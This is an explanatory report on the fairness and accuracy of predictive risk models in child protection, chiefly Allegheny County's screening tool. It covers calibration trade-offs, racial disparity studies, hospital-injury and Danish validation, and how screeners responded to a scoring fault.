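The model flags the same share of the children who will enter care in both groups, and its flags are correct equally often. But among children who will stay home, those in group A are over one and a half times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Group A has more correct flags because more of its children enter care. Because flags are correct equally often in both groups, group A also has more incorrect flags, and these fall on fewer children because fewer in group A stay home.

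If the county wants equal false positive rates, it cannot also have both equal precision and equal true positive rates. If it set the false positive rate at 12 percent in both groups and kept precision at 35 percent, the model could find only about 37 percent of the group A children who enter care, missing 95 of the 150 instead of 63. Alternatively, the county could require the same true and false positive rates in both groups and let precision vary. Then 46 percent of flagged children in group A would enter care, compared with 35 percent in group B, so a flag would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same placement rate or the model makes no mistakes.

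A calibrated model can still have different precision in two groups if, for instance, most flagged children in one group score 20 and most in the other score 16. But calibration leads to a similar conflict, which Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved at about the same time. Suppose the score is a probability and is calibrated in both groups, so each group's average score equals its placement rate *p*. Call the average score *a* among children who enter care and *b* among those who don't. Then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/(1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, *p* must be the same too. So when placement rates differ, and unless prediction is perfect, a calibrated model must give one group a higher average score than the other among children who enter care, among children who stay home, or among both.

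Chouldechova and colleagues say that placement rates in Allegheny did not differ greatly by race, but that even small differences can force significant trade-offs. They do not say which trade-offs the county should make. The theorem does not account for all of the differences they found, because it describes a model that is fair in one sense, and the copy of the AFST was neither calibrated nor equal in its error rates. Fixing the calibration could widen the gap in false positive rates, because it would raise Black children's scores relative to White children's, and at the same cutoff the model would then flag more Black children who stay home.

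Which errors matter most also depends on what a flag leads to. Chouldechova's COMPAS paper is about penalties, and she suggests that in that setting it may sometimes be best to let precision differ between groups, for example by using different cutoffs. She treats cases where a high score brings help separately. A child protection investigation is partly a penalty and partly a form of help. A high false positive rate means more needless investigations for a group, and a low true positive rate means that more of its children who will enter care go unflagged. An agency that equalizes one of these rates across groups can make the other worse for the same families.

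### If placement itself is biased

All of these tests take placement as the truth. The most serious objection to the audit is that they shouldn't, and the argument goes like this:

1. A calibration test compares scores with recorded placements.
2. A placement is a decision that caseworkers and judges make after somebody has reported the family and a screener has sent an investigator.
3. If those people are quicker to remove Black children than White children in equal danger, the placement rate overstates the danger to Black children relative to White children.
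4. A score that matches placement rates will overstate it in the same way.
5. So a score can pass the calibration test and still be biased against Black families, and the test cannot detect the problem.

Suppose there are 1,000 Black children and 1,000 White children, and 100 in each group will come to serious harm if they stay home. The agency removes 100 of the Black children and 60 of the White children. A model calibrated to removals will estimate an average risk of 10 percent for the Black children and 6 percent for the White children. These estimates match the agency's removal rates but not the risk of serious harm, which is 10 percent in both groups. More data would not correct the error, because it would contain the same pattern.

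Chouldechova and colleagues accept the reasoning. They propose an "oracle test", which is to imagine a model that predicts placement perfectly and ask which worries remain. This worry remains, because differences in how agencies report, screen and investigate families may make placement a better measure of maltreatment for some races than for others. They think the problem is arguably worse in criminal justice, where models predict arrests rather than crimes. David Robinson of Upturn, a social justice organization, put it more bluntly to Courtland: "the thing we are accurately predicting might be the imposition of injustice". The political scientist Virginia Eubanks similarly argues that the AFST's inputs are biased because people are more likely to report Black and biracial families to hotlines.

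The objection also changes how to read the audit's main result. If a score of 20 meant a 50 percent chance of placement for Black children and a 30 percent chance for White children, the audit can't show why. The Black children may have been in more danger than their records showed, in which case the score was too low for them and the county should raise it. Or the two groups may have been in similar danger and the county removed Black children more readily. Raising the score would then build that unequal treatment into the tool.

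Bias at the hotline is unlikely to have caused this gap in placements. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before the county had the AFST, its staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral about a Black child than one about a White child, and 6 points more likely when the referrals had the same risk score. If screeners set a lower threshold for Black families, the investigated Black children at any given score should include more of the milder cases and have fewer placements than the White children, but the audit found that they had more. The remaining explanations are bias in the investigation or the court, or a real difference in danger.

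### Evidence from Michigan and the nation

The objection depends on its third step, the claim that agencies remove Black children more readily than White children in equal danger. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, using more than 200,000 hotline calls in Michigan. They measured danger by whether a child left at home would be the subject of another investigation within six months. They use "unwarranted disparity" to mean a racial gap in decisions about children with the same potential for re-investigation.

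Nobody knows what would have happened at home to the children in foster care. To address this, the researchers used Michigan's rules for assigning cases. The state hotline sends each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices mostly assign investigators by rotation, so who handles a family is close to random. When a screener's calls almost never end in placement, nearly all the children on those calls stay home, where later investigations can be observed. Because assignment is nearly random, these children resemble the children on other screeners' calls. The researchers extrapolated from the screeners with the fewest placements to estimate how often children would be re-investigated if none entered care. The estimates were 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for White children.

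Even so, calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Because only 2 percent of all calls ended in placement, the researchers describe this as a relative gap of 55 percent. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of the gap and investigators for the rest. In Michigan, supervisors and judges rarely disagree with an investigator who wants to remove a child, so requiring a judge's order may do little to correct bias in the investigation.

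Among children who would be re-investigated if left at home, 8.5 percent of calls about Black children led to placement, compared with 4.5 percent of calls about White children. Among other children, the gap was about half a point. For the children who would be re-investigated, White investigators placed Black children at a rate 8.4 points higher than White children, while Black investigators placed Black children at a rate 5.7 points lower. Differences in danger between Black and White families can't easily explain why the gap reverses with the investigator's race.

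Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan may be leaving too many White children in dangerous homes. They do not conclude that it removes too many Black children, since earlier research there found that children in borderline cases did better in foster care, with less later maltreatment and fewer criminal convictions. The distinction matters a great deal for policy, but the problem with the calibration test remains either way, because a placement corresponds to a different level of danger depending on race, and a model trained on placements will learn the difference.

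The pattern extends beyond Michigan. In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) used federal data on 23 million investigations from 2008 to 2020. Because the data lacked random assignment, they calculated a range for the disparity. At one end they assumed that every child in foster care would have been re-investigated if left at home, and at the other that these children would have been re-investigated at the same rate as children who stayed home. The disparity was between 0.17 and 1.66 percentage points, with a central estimate of 1.22. It was again much larger, by a factor of about five, among children with the potential for re-investigation. The overall disparity fell from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children. In eight states, White children were more likely than Black children to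 enter care.

The federal data are of little use for Allegheny County because they leave out Pennsylvania's neglect referrals, the only ones the AFST can affect. Unequal removal is plausible for those referrals, but nobody has measured it in this way.

### The case for real differences in risk

Other researchers think the racial gaps mostly reflect differences in what children are exposed to. Black children are almost twice as likely as White children to be referred to a child protection agency, according to *Data Show Disparities in Referrals to Child Protective Services*, a university news item from the Brown School. In *Racial/ethnic differences in Child Protective Services reporting, substantiation, and placement*, Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the gap in reporting from 2005 to 2019 with gaps in figures that child protection agencies don't produce, such as child poverty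 and infant mortality. The gaps in poverty and infant deaths were wider, and they concluded there was no evidence that Black children were overreported relative to these risks. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the AFST's developers, co-wrote the paper.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite further studies in which the racial gaps in referrals and placements shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers adjusted for income. Baron and colleagues object to this adjustment. If agencies watch poor families more closely, and Black families are more often poor, comparing only families with equal incomes hides one way the system treats the groups differently. The disagreement is partly about what counts as discrimination. A rule that is harsh on poor families may treat poor Black and poor White families identically and still lead agencies to remove more Black children than the danger to them warrants.

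The two sets of findings could both be true. The study by Drake and colleagues compares how often people report families with the hardships in the whole population, and the Michigan study covers what agencies do after a report. Callers could report Black families in proportion to their risk while investigators still treat the reported families unequally.

They do conflict over how to measure danger. A family is re-investigated only if someone calls again and the agency screens the call in, so the measure depends on the same public and the same agencies. Baron and colleagues point out that if people report Black families too readily, Black children's danger will look greater than it is and the true disparity will be larger than their estimate. But if the Brown School is right that Black children's risks exceed their rate of referral by more than White children's do, re-investigation may understate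 the danger to Black children, and some of the Michigan disparity would be warranted. Poverty and infant mortality aren't measures of maltreatment either, though, and a comparison of whole populations can't show how an investigator would treat two particular families. The Michigan study seems the better guide to whether placement decisions are biased, because the effect of the investigator's race is harder to explain away.

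### Correcting the score by race

Chouldechova and colleagues said they might recalibrate the AFST within each racial group, depending on what they found to be the cause of the miscalibration. They would calculate the actual placement rate at each score separately for Black and White children, then replace the scores with new ones based on those rates. A White child's score of 20 and a Black child's score of 18 would become the same score. Adding race to the model as a variable does much the same thing less thoroughly.

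Both methods give two families with identical records different scores if their races differ. Many people find that wrong in itself, and US courts apply their strictest standard of review when a government classifies people by race. But the ethical review that the county commissioned from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill concluded that the model could include race if this substantively improved its predictions. The developers found that including race barely improved them, so they left it out.

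That test may have been too narrow. Recalibrating scores within a group changes the risk each score represents but not the order of the children in the group, so measures of ranking such as the AUC may hardly change. A score of 20 can therefore badly misstate the risk for White children even when adding race to the model barely improves its overall accuracy.

A model can still reflect race without including it as a variable. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) reviews the standard criticism of leaving race out, which is that other variables can stand in for it, as ZIP code often does. The AFST had no race variable, but it used ZIP-code poverty figures and jail records, and it was miscalibrated by race.

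The argument for recalibration is that screeners and supervisors apply one cutoff to everyone, so they need a given score to mean the same chance of placement for every child. The argument against it is that placements may themselves be biased. If the county was quicker to remove Black children, recalibration would raise every Black child's score because of that bias and send more investigators to Black families. Those investigations could lead to more placements, which would appear to confirm the new scores. The uncorrected AFST understated Black children's chance of placement, but if placements were biased, its scores might have been closer to the real danger.

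Any correction by race also depends on accurate records of race. *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, found that investigators had recorded a race that did not match the child's own description for 8 to 9 percent of Black and White children. These errors hid about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placement. If Allegheny's records had similar errors, the true gap at a score of 20 was probably wider than the audit found. A county would also have to decide which correction to apply to mixed-race children, who had the highest false positive rate, and to children of unknown race.

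Another approach is to give up equal meaning and choose cutoffs that equalize error rates across groups. Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a model like the AFST, who slightly preferred equal error rates to leaving race out or flagging equal shares of each group. Because the sample was small and the preference slight, this is only a hint of what the public might want. Equal error rates also have the same weakness as calibration, since they too count a flagged child who is placed as a correct prediction and one who stays home as a false alarm.

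To choose among these corrections, the county would need to know whether Black children who scored 20 were in more danger than White children who scored 20. It can't learn this from placement records, because caseworkers and judges decide placements. An outcome they don't decide, such as a hospital visit for an injury, is a better measure of danger.

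## Whether predicted foster-care entry measures harm to children

In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues proposed an oracle test, which starts from an imaginary model that always correctly predicts whether a child will enter foster care. Any remaining concern about such a model must be about something other than its accuracy, and they discuss four such concerns.

Placement may measure danger better for some children than for others. If two boys are in equal danger at home, but one's grandmother takes him in before the case reaches a judge, a model that predicts placement perfectly will flag only the other boy. If families in some communities make such arrangements more often, placement will understate the danger to their children. Racial bias in removals, which the 2018 audit could not rule out, would distort the prediction in a similar way.

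Placement is also only part of what a screener must consider. A mother who can no longer cope with her teenage son may need the county's help even if no court would remove him, yet a model that predicted placement perfectly would give him the lowest possible score. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a model suited to screening may be a poor guide to later decisions, such as whether to accept a family for services.

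Another worry is that the score doesn't explain why a family is considered high-risk. A family with a jail record and four earlier referrals might score 19, but the score doesn't show whether the underlying problem is violence, drugs or repeated calls from a neighbor. Publishing the formula would help only a little, because its weights don't identify causes.

Even a perfect prediction of foster-care entry would not show what the county should do for the child. For example, two girls may both be certain to enter foster care if the county does nothing. Treating one girl's mother for addiction would keep that girl at home, but no service the county offers would keep the other at home. Both girls would get the same score because standard prediction methods, as Chouldechova and colleagues put it, "model the data as it is, not as it might be".

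Most of the later research concerns the first worry. Researchers test whether children with high scores suffer more harm, using measures of harm that do not depend on decisions by child protection staff.

### Hospital visits for injuries

The AFST's developers matched the county's referral records to those of UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most children in the county use this hospital, whatever their family's income, so its records are less skewed by income than those of public benefit programs. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) reports the main results for 47,305 children with a referral between April 2010 and May 2016. Their average age was 8, and about 60 percent were Black. The researchers compared children in the highest 5 percent of scores with those in the bottom half, counting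 both emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Children with a hospital visit, per 100 | Highest 5% of scores | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

(Microsoft's copy of the abstract gives these as rates per 1,000, but the confidence intervals fit only rates per 100.)

They also looked at cancer, which maltreatment is not expected to cause. If high-scoring families took their children to this hospital more often, those children should also have had more cancer visits. They found no association between scores and cancer.

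The study's results count against the most pessimistic view of the AFST, that it predicts only how officials will behave, because officials' habits alone would not make high-scoring children nine times as likely to go to hospital with an injury from abuse. But Vaithianathan's claim in AUT's *Algorithm sensitive to child injury risk* (2020) that the study settled the long debate about removal as a proxy for harm goes too far.

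The absolute numbers are less impressive than the ratios. About 98 of every 100 children in the top 5 percent of scores had no hospital visit for abuse. The bottom half had about a ninth of the top group's rate but ten times as many children, so it had at least as many cases, roughly 50 in each group. A county that investigated only the top 5 percent would miss at least half of these children, even before counting the 45 percent with scores in between.

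Injuries can also affect the scores. A doctor who treats a suspicious injury has to report it, and that referral goes into the records the model uses. In their methodology report for version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues tried four ways of pairing scores with injuries. They used either the child's highest score or the score from a randomly chosen referral, and counted either all injuries or only those after the referral. Choosing a referral at random keeps children with many referrals from having more chances at a high score. Children with higher scores had more injuries under all four methods.

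Even a clear correlation with hospital-treated injuries is limited evidence about the AFST, because the tool can affect only neglect referrals. A toddler left alone all day, or a child who goes without food, may never have such an injury. Poverty could also explain part of the link with injuries of any kind, because poor families may have more accidents as well as more records in the county's databases.

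Vaithianathan also suggested that more intervention for high-scoring children might reduce harm. The hospital records can't show this because they don't compare similar children who did and did not get help. The randomized trial in Colorado, which measured hospital injuries, is better evidence on that point.

### Injuries and race

The version 2 report also gives results by race, as odds ratios. It compares the roughly one quarter of referrals above the cutoff for the screen-in default with all the others, and counts only hospital visits after the referral. The odds of a visit are the number of children who had one divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 1 means the odds were the same in both groups.

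| Odds ratio, high-risk versus other referrals | All children | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These ratios are much smaller than those in the 2020 study, at least partly because they compare the top quarter with everyone else instead of the top 5 percent with the bottom half.

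For every kind of harm, a high score was a stronger sign of a later hospital visit for non-Black children than for Black children. Vaithianathan told AUT that the AFST was particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, and that "we are potentially under protecting these children". The Michigan research on placement similarly suggested that the state was leaving too many White children in dangerous homes.

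The 2018 audit left open whether Black children who scored 20 entered foster care more often than White children because they were in more danger or because the county removed them more readily. If they were in more danger, a high score should probably have been at least as strong a sign of injury for Black children as for others. It was a weaker sign, which points toward unequal treatment.

However, an odds ratio compares high-scoring children with lower-scoring children of the same race, not with high-scoring children of another race. In an invented example, 10 percent of lower-scoring Black children and 7 percent of lower-scoring non-Black children have an injury visit. With the odds ratios in the table, about 13.5 percent of high-scoring Black children and 12.5 percent of high-scoring non-Black children would have one, so the rate would still be slightly higher for Black children. To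 answer the audit's question, the county would need to compare the injury rates of Black and non-Black children at each score.

The odds ratio for cancer among non-Black children is another reason for caution. It was 1.68, slightly higher than the ratio for abuse, and its confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. This is hard to square with Vaithianathan and colleagues' conclusion that the score identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. The cancer result may be due to chance, as cancer is rare in children and the table contains a dozen ratios. It could also mean that high-scoring non-Black families use this hospital more than other non-Black families, in which case the injury ratios for non-Black children are also too high.

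Hospital records of abuse also depend on somebody's judgment. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* describes a study of injured children in which being Black was associated with suspected abuse even after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic factors and differences between hospitals. The association was small, with an odds ratio of 1.10. The odds ratio for Hispanic children was 0.71. Counting injuries of every kind avoids most of this problem, but it includes accidental injuries, such as those from bicycle falls.

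Training a model on medical signs of maltreatment instead of placement would not easily solve this problem. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* tested models built entirely on claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Their accuracy was low to moderate, and the paper advises against using them in place of human judgment.

### Crime, illness and school absence in Denmark

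Denmark's national registers cover crime, health and schooling, so researchers there could check a model against many more outcomes. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, used 173,044 referrals from April 2016 to December 2017 to predict whether the authorities would remove the child within four months, the legal time limit for an investigation. The authorities did so after 3.6 percent of referrals. The researchers kept all of a mother's children together when dividing the data, which avoided the sibling problem that had inflated the AFST's first results. No Danish agency has used their model on real cases.

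The best model, which used XGBoost, had an AUC of 0.873, or 0.859 when limited to information that caseworkers could legally see. Both figures are well above the AFST's, but the model predicted removal within four months, which is a different task from the AFST's prediction of removal within two years.

The researchers then looked at what happened to the children in 2018. They divided the scores into ten equal groups and compared the top two with the bottom two. For high-scoring children aged 15 or over, the odds of facing a criminal charge were 8.4 times as high as for low-scoring ones. The odds of being the victim of a crime were 5.9 times as high. High-scoring children also had more physical and mental illness, worse teeth and more unauthorized absence from school.

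Removal itself can disrupt a child's life, which might explain some of these problems. But Rosholm and colleagues found much the same pattern when they looked only at children for whom the authorities had taken no action in the first four months. The AFST's hospital studies did not include a similar check.

The Danish results also have other possible explanations. For these comparisons, Rosholm and colleagues used a version of the model that already had data on each child's criminal record, health and schooling. A model that has data on past offenses should predict future ones to some degree, whether or not anyone has mistreated the child. This is probably not the main explanation, because the most influential variables were the child's age and the family's history with child protection. But a teenager's criminal charge or absence from school may have causes other than maltreatment. Rosholm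 and colleagues call such correlations necessary but not sufficient evidence and say they cannot claim that the model directly predicts maltreatment, which is a more careful conclusion than Vaithianathan's.

They also found that a regression with only seven variables still had an AUC of about 0.82. Six of the seven describe the authorities' earlier dealings with the child, such as the number of referrals in the past six months and whether a support service was already under way. The seventh is whether the child lives with a parent. Rosholm and colleagues see the small model's accuracy as good news for countries without detailed registers. One would also expect this accuracy if the model had mainly learned to predict what an agency will do next from what it has done before. Families with serious problems tend to have long histories with the authorities, so it is hard to tell whether the model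 is predicting agency decisions or danger to the child. The outcomes from outside child protection are the best reason to think that it has learned something about danger as well.

To see whether a model could have caught caseworkers' mistakes, the researchers looked at referrals that led to no intervention in the first four months. The authorities intervened in 15.2 percent of these cases during the next eight months, which the researchers treat as a sign that the authorities should have acted sooner. Among later removals, a little over 60 percent had scored in the top fifth, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance. Among later interventions of all kinds, most of which were support services, the share was only about 30 percent. Some of these delays may not have been mistakes, because a family's situation can get worse after an investigation ends.

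### The model against the checklist in California

Even an imperfect proxy may be better than what an agency already uses. *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, a project page from CSDA, the Auckland developers' research center, describes a test that ran from 2016 to June 2018. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein modeled the California tool closely on the AFST, but they used only child protection records because California has no combined data system like Allegheny's. They compared the model with the Structured Decision Making risk assessment, a checklist the state had used since 1998.

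The checklist put about 7 percent of children in its highest category. The researchers took the same share of children from the top of the model's ranking and followed both groups for two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives the results:

| Outcome | Model's top 7% | Checklist's top 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Entered foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three more referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
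| Confirmed allegation of abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The first row favors the model, because the researchers trained it to predict placement, while the checklist was designed for a different purpose. The second row has a similar problem, because they also trained the model to predict repeated referrals. Confirmed maltreatment is the fairest comparison, because the checklist is meant to predict it. The model's relative lead was largest on that outcome. Children in the checklist's top category were hardly more likely to have a later confirmed allegation than those in its second-highest category, where 12.3 percent had one.

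California's caseworkers used the checklist but had no access to the model's scores, so only the checklist could have influenced their decisions. If they gave more help to families with the highest checklist rating, and the help worked, fewer of those children would have had another confirmed allegation, and the checklist would look less accurate than it was. A high rating could also have made caseworkers more willing to remove a child, which would make the checklist look better at predicting foster-care entry.

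All three outcomes come from child protection records. In a preliminary check against more serious harm, the researchers looked at children with earlier referrals who had died or nearly died from maltreatment. The model would have put 59 percent of them in the top tenth of scores on at least one referral. Deaths from cancer showed no relationship with the scores. Using each child's highest score again makes the model look better, because children with many referrals had more chances to reach the top tenth.

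The comparison with checklists is now central to the federal government's case for these models. *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families, describes manual tools as having "minimal predictive accuracy" and predictive models as more accurate and consistent. The California results support this for outcomes that agencies record, though the model's developers produced those results.

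### Why an English test reached the opposite verdict

In September 2020, What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organization in England, published a test of 24 models it had built with four local authorities. Each model predicted one of eight outcomes, such as whether a child whose case had been closed would return within a year and need a formal protection plan or a place in care (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021, *Machine learning in children's services*). Before starting the analysis, the researchers decided that a model would need an average precision above 0.65 to count as a success. None of the 24 models met this threshold, although the researchers considered even 0.65 too low for use in practice.

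Average precision is calculated from a list of children ranked from the highest score to the lowest. Each child who had the outcome is given the share of children up to and including that point who had it, and average precision is the mean of those shares. If the first and fourth children on a list of five had the outcome, the shares are 1 in 1 and 2 in 4, and the average precision is 0.75. Random guessing gives an average precision roughly equal to the share of all children who have the outcome. That share was between 2 and 7 percent for seven of the eight English outcomes, so an average precision of 0.65 was far above chance.

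Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four out of five children at risk and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. Clayton and colleagues worried that a low score might discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

The AFST would almost certainly have failed the same test. Even among children with the highest score, no more than about half entered foster care, and precision falls as children with lower scores are included, so average precision could hardly reach 0.65. Rosholm and colleagues report 0.23 on a nearly identical measure for the Danish model, although its AUC was 0.87. They warn against comparing this measure across datasets because it depends heavily on how common the outcome is. For removals in Denmark, 0.23 is about seven times what random guessing would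 achieve.

Clayton and colleagues did not rely on the AUC because they thought a good result mostly reflected the "easy win" of recognizing children who were not at risk. This criticism is slightly overstated, since a model that rated every child as low risk would score only 0.5. But they were right that a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. In the Danish data, about 82 percent of children in the top tenth of risk scores were still at home after four months.

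The error rates also depend on the cutoff. If 40 of 1,000 children will have the outcome, a model that performs at the English average flags about 20 children, 8 of them correctly, and misses 32. An agency that used the Danish model to flag the top fifth of risk scores would flag 200 of 1,000 referrals, including about 25 of the 34 that lead to removal. It would miss about 9, but about 175 of the flagged referrals would not lead to removal. With a lower cutoff, the English models could have flagged more children and missed fewer.

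The harsh standard doesn't fully explain the English results. Only 10 of the 24 models had an AUC above 0.65, while the copy of the AFST had 0.74, so most of them were worse at ranking children. The researchers had three to seven years of data from each authority and found that more cases might have improved just over half of the models. Adding the text of social workers' reports improved some models and worsened others. Michael Sanders, a co-author who led What Works, told Community Care that changes in staff and working methods probably made the text less reliable. Several of the predictions were also made after a social worker had closed the case or finished helping the family, when many of the obvious risks would have been dealt with.

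The English and Californian researchers also asked different questions. What Works asked whether a model was good enough for social workers to rely on, but did not measure how well social workers could predict the same outcomes. The California study compared a model with an existing tool and set no minimum standard. A model can outperform a checklist and still be wrong about most of the children it flags. Sanders told Community Care that anyone who says predictive models work should publish how well they perform. The AFST's developers had already done so, but What Works had less of a stake in whether the models worked.

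Neither side's accuracy figures show how well a model predicts harm to children. All eight outcomes predicted in England were actions by children's services, such as reopening a case or putting a child on a protection plan. A model could predict these actions perfectly and still might not identify which children were harmed.

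## How screeners used the scores, including when the scores were wrong

A fair and accurate score can still lead to unfair or inaccurate decisions, because a screener and a supervisor decide what to do with it. In 2018, Chouldechova and colleagues called fairness "a process property, not just a model property". Suppose two families both score 19 on the AFST and have the same real chance of placement. If one supervisor overrides half of all screen-in defaults and another overrides almost none, whether the county investigates a family depends on who is working that day, however good the model is.

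### The first year

The county has deliberately let screeners ignore the score from the start. Allegheny County DHS (2024) says they always keep the discretion to weigh it with everything else they know, but also lists more consistent use of data among the tool's main aims. That consistency is harder to achieve if staff can disregard the tool.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined decisions on 11,157 referrals from the tool's early use. Staff closed fewer referrals as the score rose, and the number closed dropped sharply at 18, where investigation became the default. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four of these defaults, though the rate varied among supervisors. Staff investigated more than a quarter of referrals at every score, even the lowest.

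The screeners' own ratings predicted their decisions much better than the AFST score did. Each screener enters a risk rating and a safety rating before running the AFST, and the researchers multiplied the two to get a number from 1 to 9. This number had no clear relationship with the AFST score. The two partly measured different things, since the first AFST left out the allegation and the safety rating is about present danger. A family with a minor allegation and a long history could get a 1 from the screener and a 19 from the model. The close match between ratings and decisions is partly to be expected, because the same person enters the ratings and recommends the decision, and a screener who has just recorded that a child is in present danger will rarely recommend closing the referral.

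Chouldechova and colleagues found the overrides of the highest scores hard to explain. They suggested that some might involve calls from Pennsylvania's new statewide hotline, which the county handled slightly differently, in a process that the tool did not fit well. They also suggested that the model might be performing worse in daily use than in testing, which would justify some overrides. It was performing worse, but this turned out to explain few of them.

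### The scoring fault

From August 2016 until February 2019, the AFST calculated many of its scores from wrong information. When a screener ran the tool, some database queries returned zero where the true value was higher, so the model could record no earlier referrals for a mother who had four. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how people respond to wrong scores in real cases, an experiment that would be unethical to run on purpose. They praise the county for disclosing the fault, which few organizations do.

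*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault but could look up the correct records in the county's database. During the first four months, a separate problem kept the tool from scoring children with no earlier records, such as newborns.

Rerunning the model on the right inputs gave the score that each screener should have seen. This corrected score fixes the calculation, but it can still differ from the child's actual risk. A few of the differences between shown and corrected scores reflect changes in people's roles on a referral rather than errors, such as when staff identify a different adult as the alleged perpetrator.

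Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer follow-up from 2022 with the same main title, report how common the errors were. They counted 10,946 referrals between August 2016 and December 2017 on which staff had a real choice. The shown score was too low for 53 percent of them, too high for 24 percent and right for only 22 percent. Most of the errors were small, but even a small error could move a referral across the cutoff for the screen-in default:

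| | Default shown | Default not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected score called for the default | 891 | 1,958 |
| Corrected score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

The tool should have applied the default to 2,849 referrals but failed to do so for more than two thirds of them. It showed a default for 932 referrals, and only 41 of those defaults were mistaken. Supervisors overrode nearly one in four of the 932, too many for mistaken defaults to explain.

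### Whether staff followed wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for two habits known from other fields, automation bias and algorithm aversion, and found that Allegheny's staff fit neither pattern. Automation bias is following a machine's advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

Screeners took the tool into account. Before its launch, staff investigated 58 percent of the referrals whose corrected score would have triggered the default, and afterward they investigated 71 percent. In the follow-up, which used a somewhat different sample, the rate rose from 65 to 77 percent for these referrals and fell from 61 to 49 percent for the rest. Investigation rates in 2015 were similar to those in the months of 2016 before the launch, so the tool is the most likely cause of the change.

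Staff did not follow the score blindly. Among referrals with a shown score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose corrected score was higher than the shown one, but only about 30 percent of the others. Of the families investigated, the county accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Investigators never see the score, so this is fairly good evidence that the screeners were right to want a closer look at the first group.

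When the corrected score met the threshold for a default, staff investigated at about the same rate whether or not the default appeared. This was true whatever score they saw, even if the placement score shown was more than 12 points too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at referrals where the default did appear. Staff investigated 66 percent of these overall, but 57 percent of those where the default was a mistake. The follow-up found only 41 mistaken defaults in the same period, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

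The follow-up also made a more useful comparison, between referrals with mistaken defaults and referrals with the same corrected score but no default. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken default, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but they took the two together as a hint of automation bias. This is compatible with the 2020 result, since staff may have investigated mistaken defaults less often than correct ones but still more often than if no default had appeared.

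### The limits of the natural experiment

The evidence on scores that were too low comes from thousands of referrals, but its main weakness is that the errors were not random, which more data would not fix. A query that wrongly returns zero affects the score only if the family has something on record. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from a referral's other characteristics. They also found that, among referrals with the same corrected score, those originally scored too low led to services more often than those scored correctly, so the families scored too low were riskier than even the corrected score indicated. If a low score made staff slightly less likely to investigate, the extra risk could have hidden that effect.

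The best check would be to calculate the faulty scores for referrals from before the launch and see how staff treated similar families without the tool. This isn't possible because neither the county nor the researchers have been able to reproduce the fault.

A screener who never looked at the score would also have produced much the same pattern. That screener would decide from the caller's account and the county's records, and the corrected score is based on the same records. The change at launch shows that staff paid some attention to the tool, but the first-year data suggest that they relied mainly on their own judgment. They may have kept to views they had already formed, despite the score, rather than noticed that particular scores were wrong.

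The fault also raised the question of whether staff were more willing to override the tool for some families than for others. Studies of bail have found that judges' uneven use of risk scores widened racial gaps. Fogliato and colleagues found no such pattern in Allegheny. The share of referrals investigated fell from 68 to 62 percent when at least one child was Black and from 59 to 53 percent for other referrals. The gap stayed at nine points, but it would have been wider if the tool alone had made the decisions. In neighborhoods where at least a fifth of households were poor, the share fell from 66 to 58 percent, compared with a fall from 61 to 57 percent elsewhere. The gap between neighborhoods therefore narrowed in the unadjusted figures, but the researchers' regression, which adjusted for the allegations, the month and the screener, did not confirm the narrowing.

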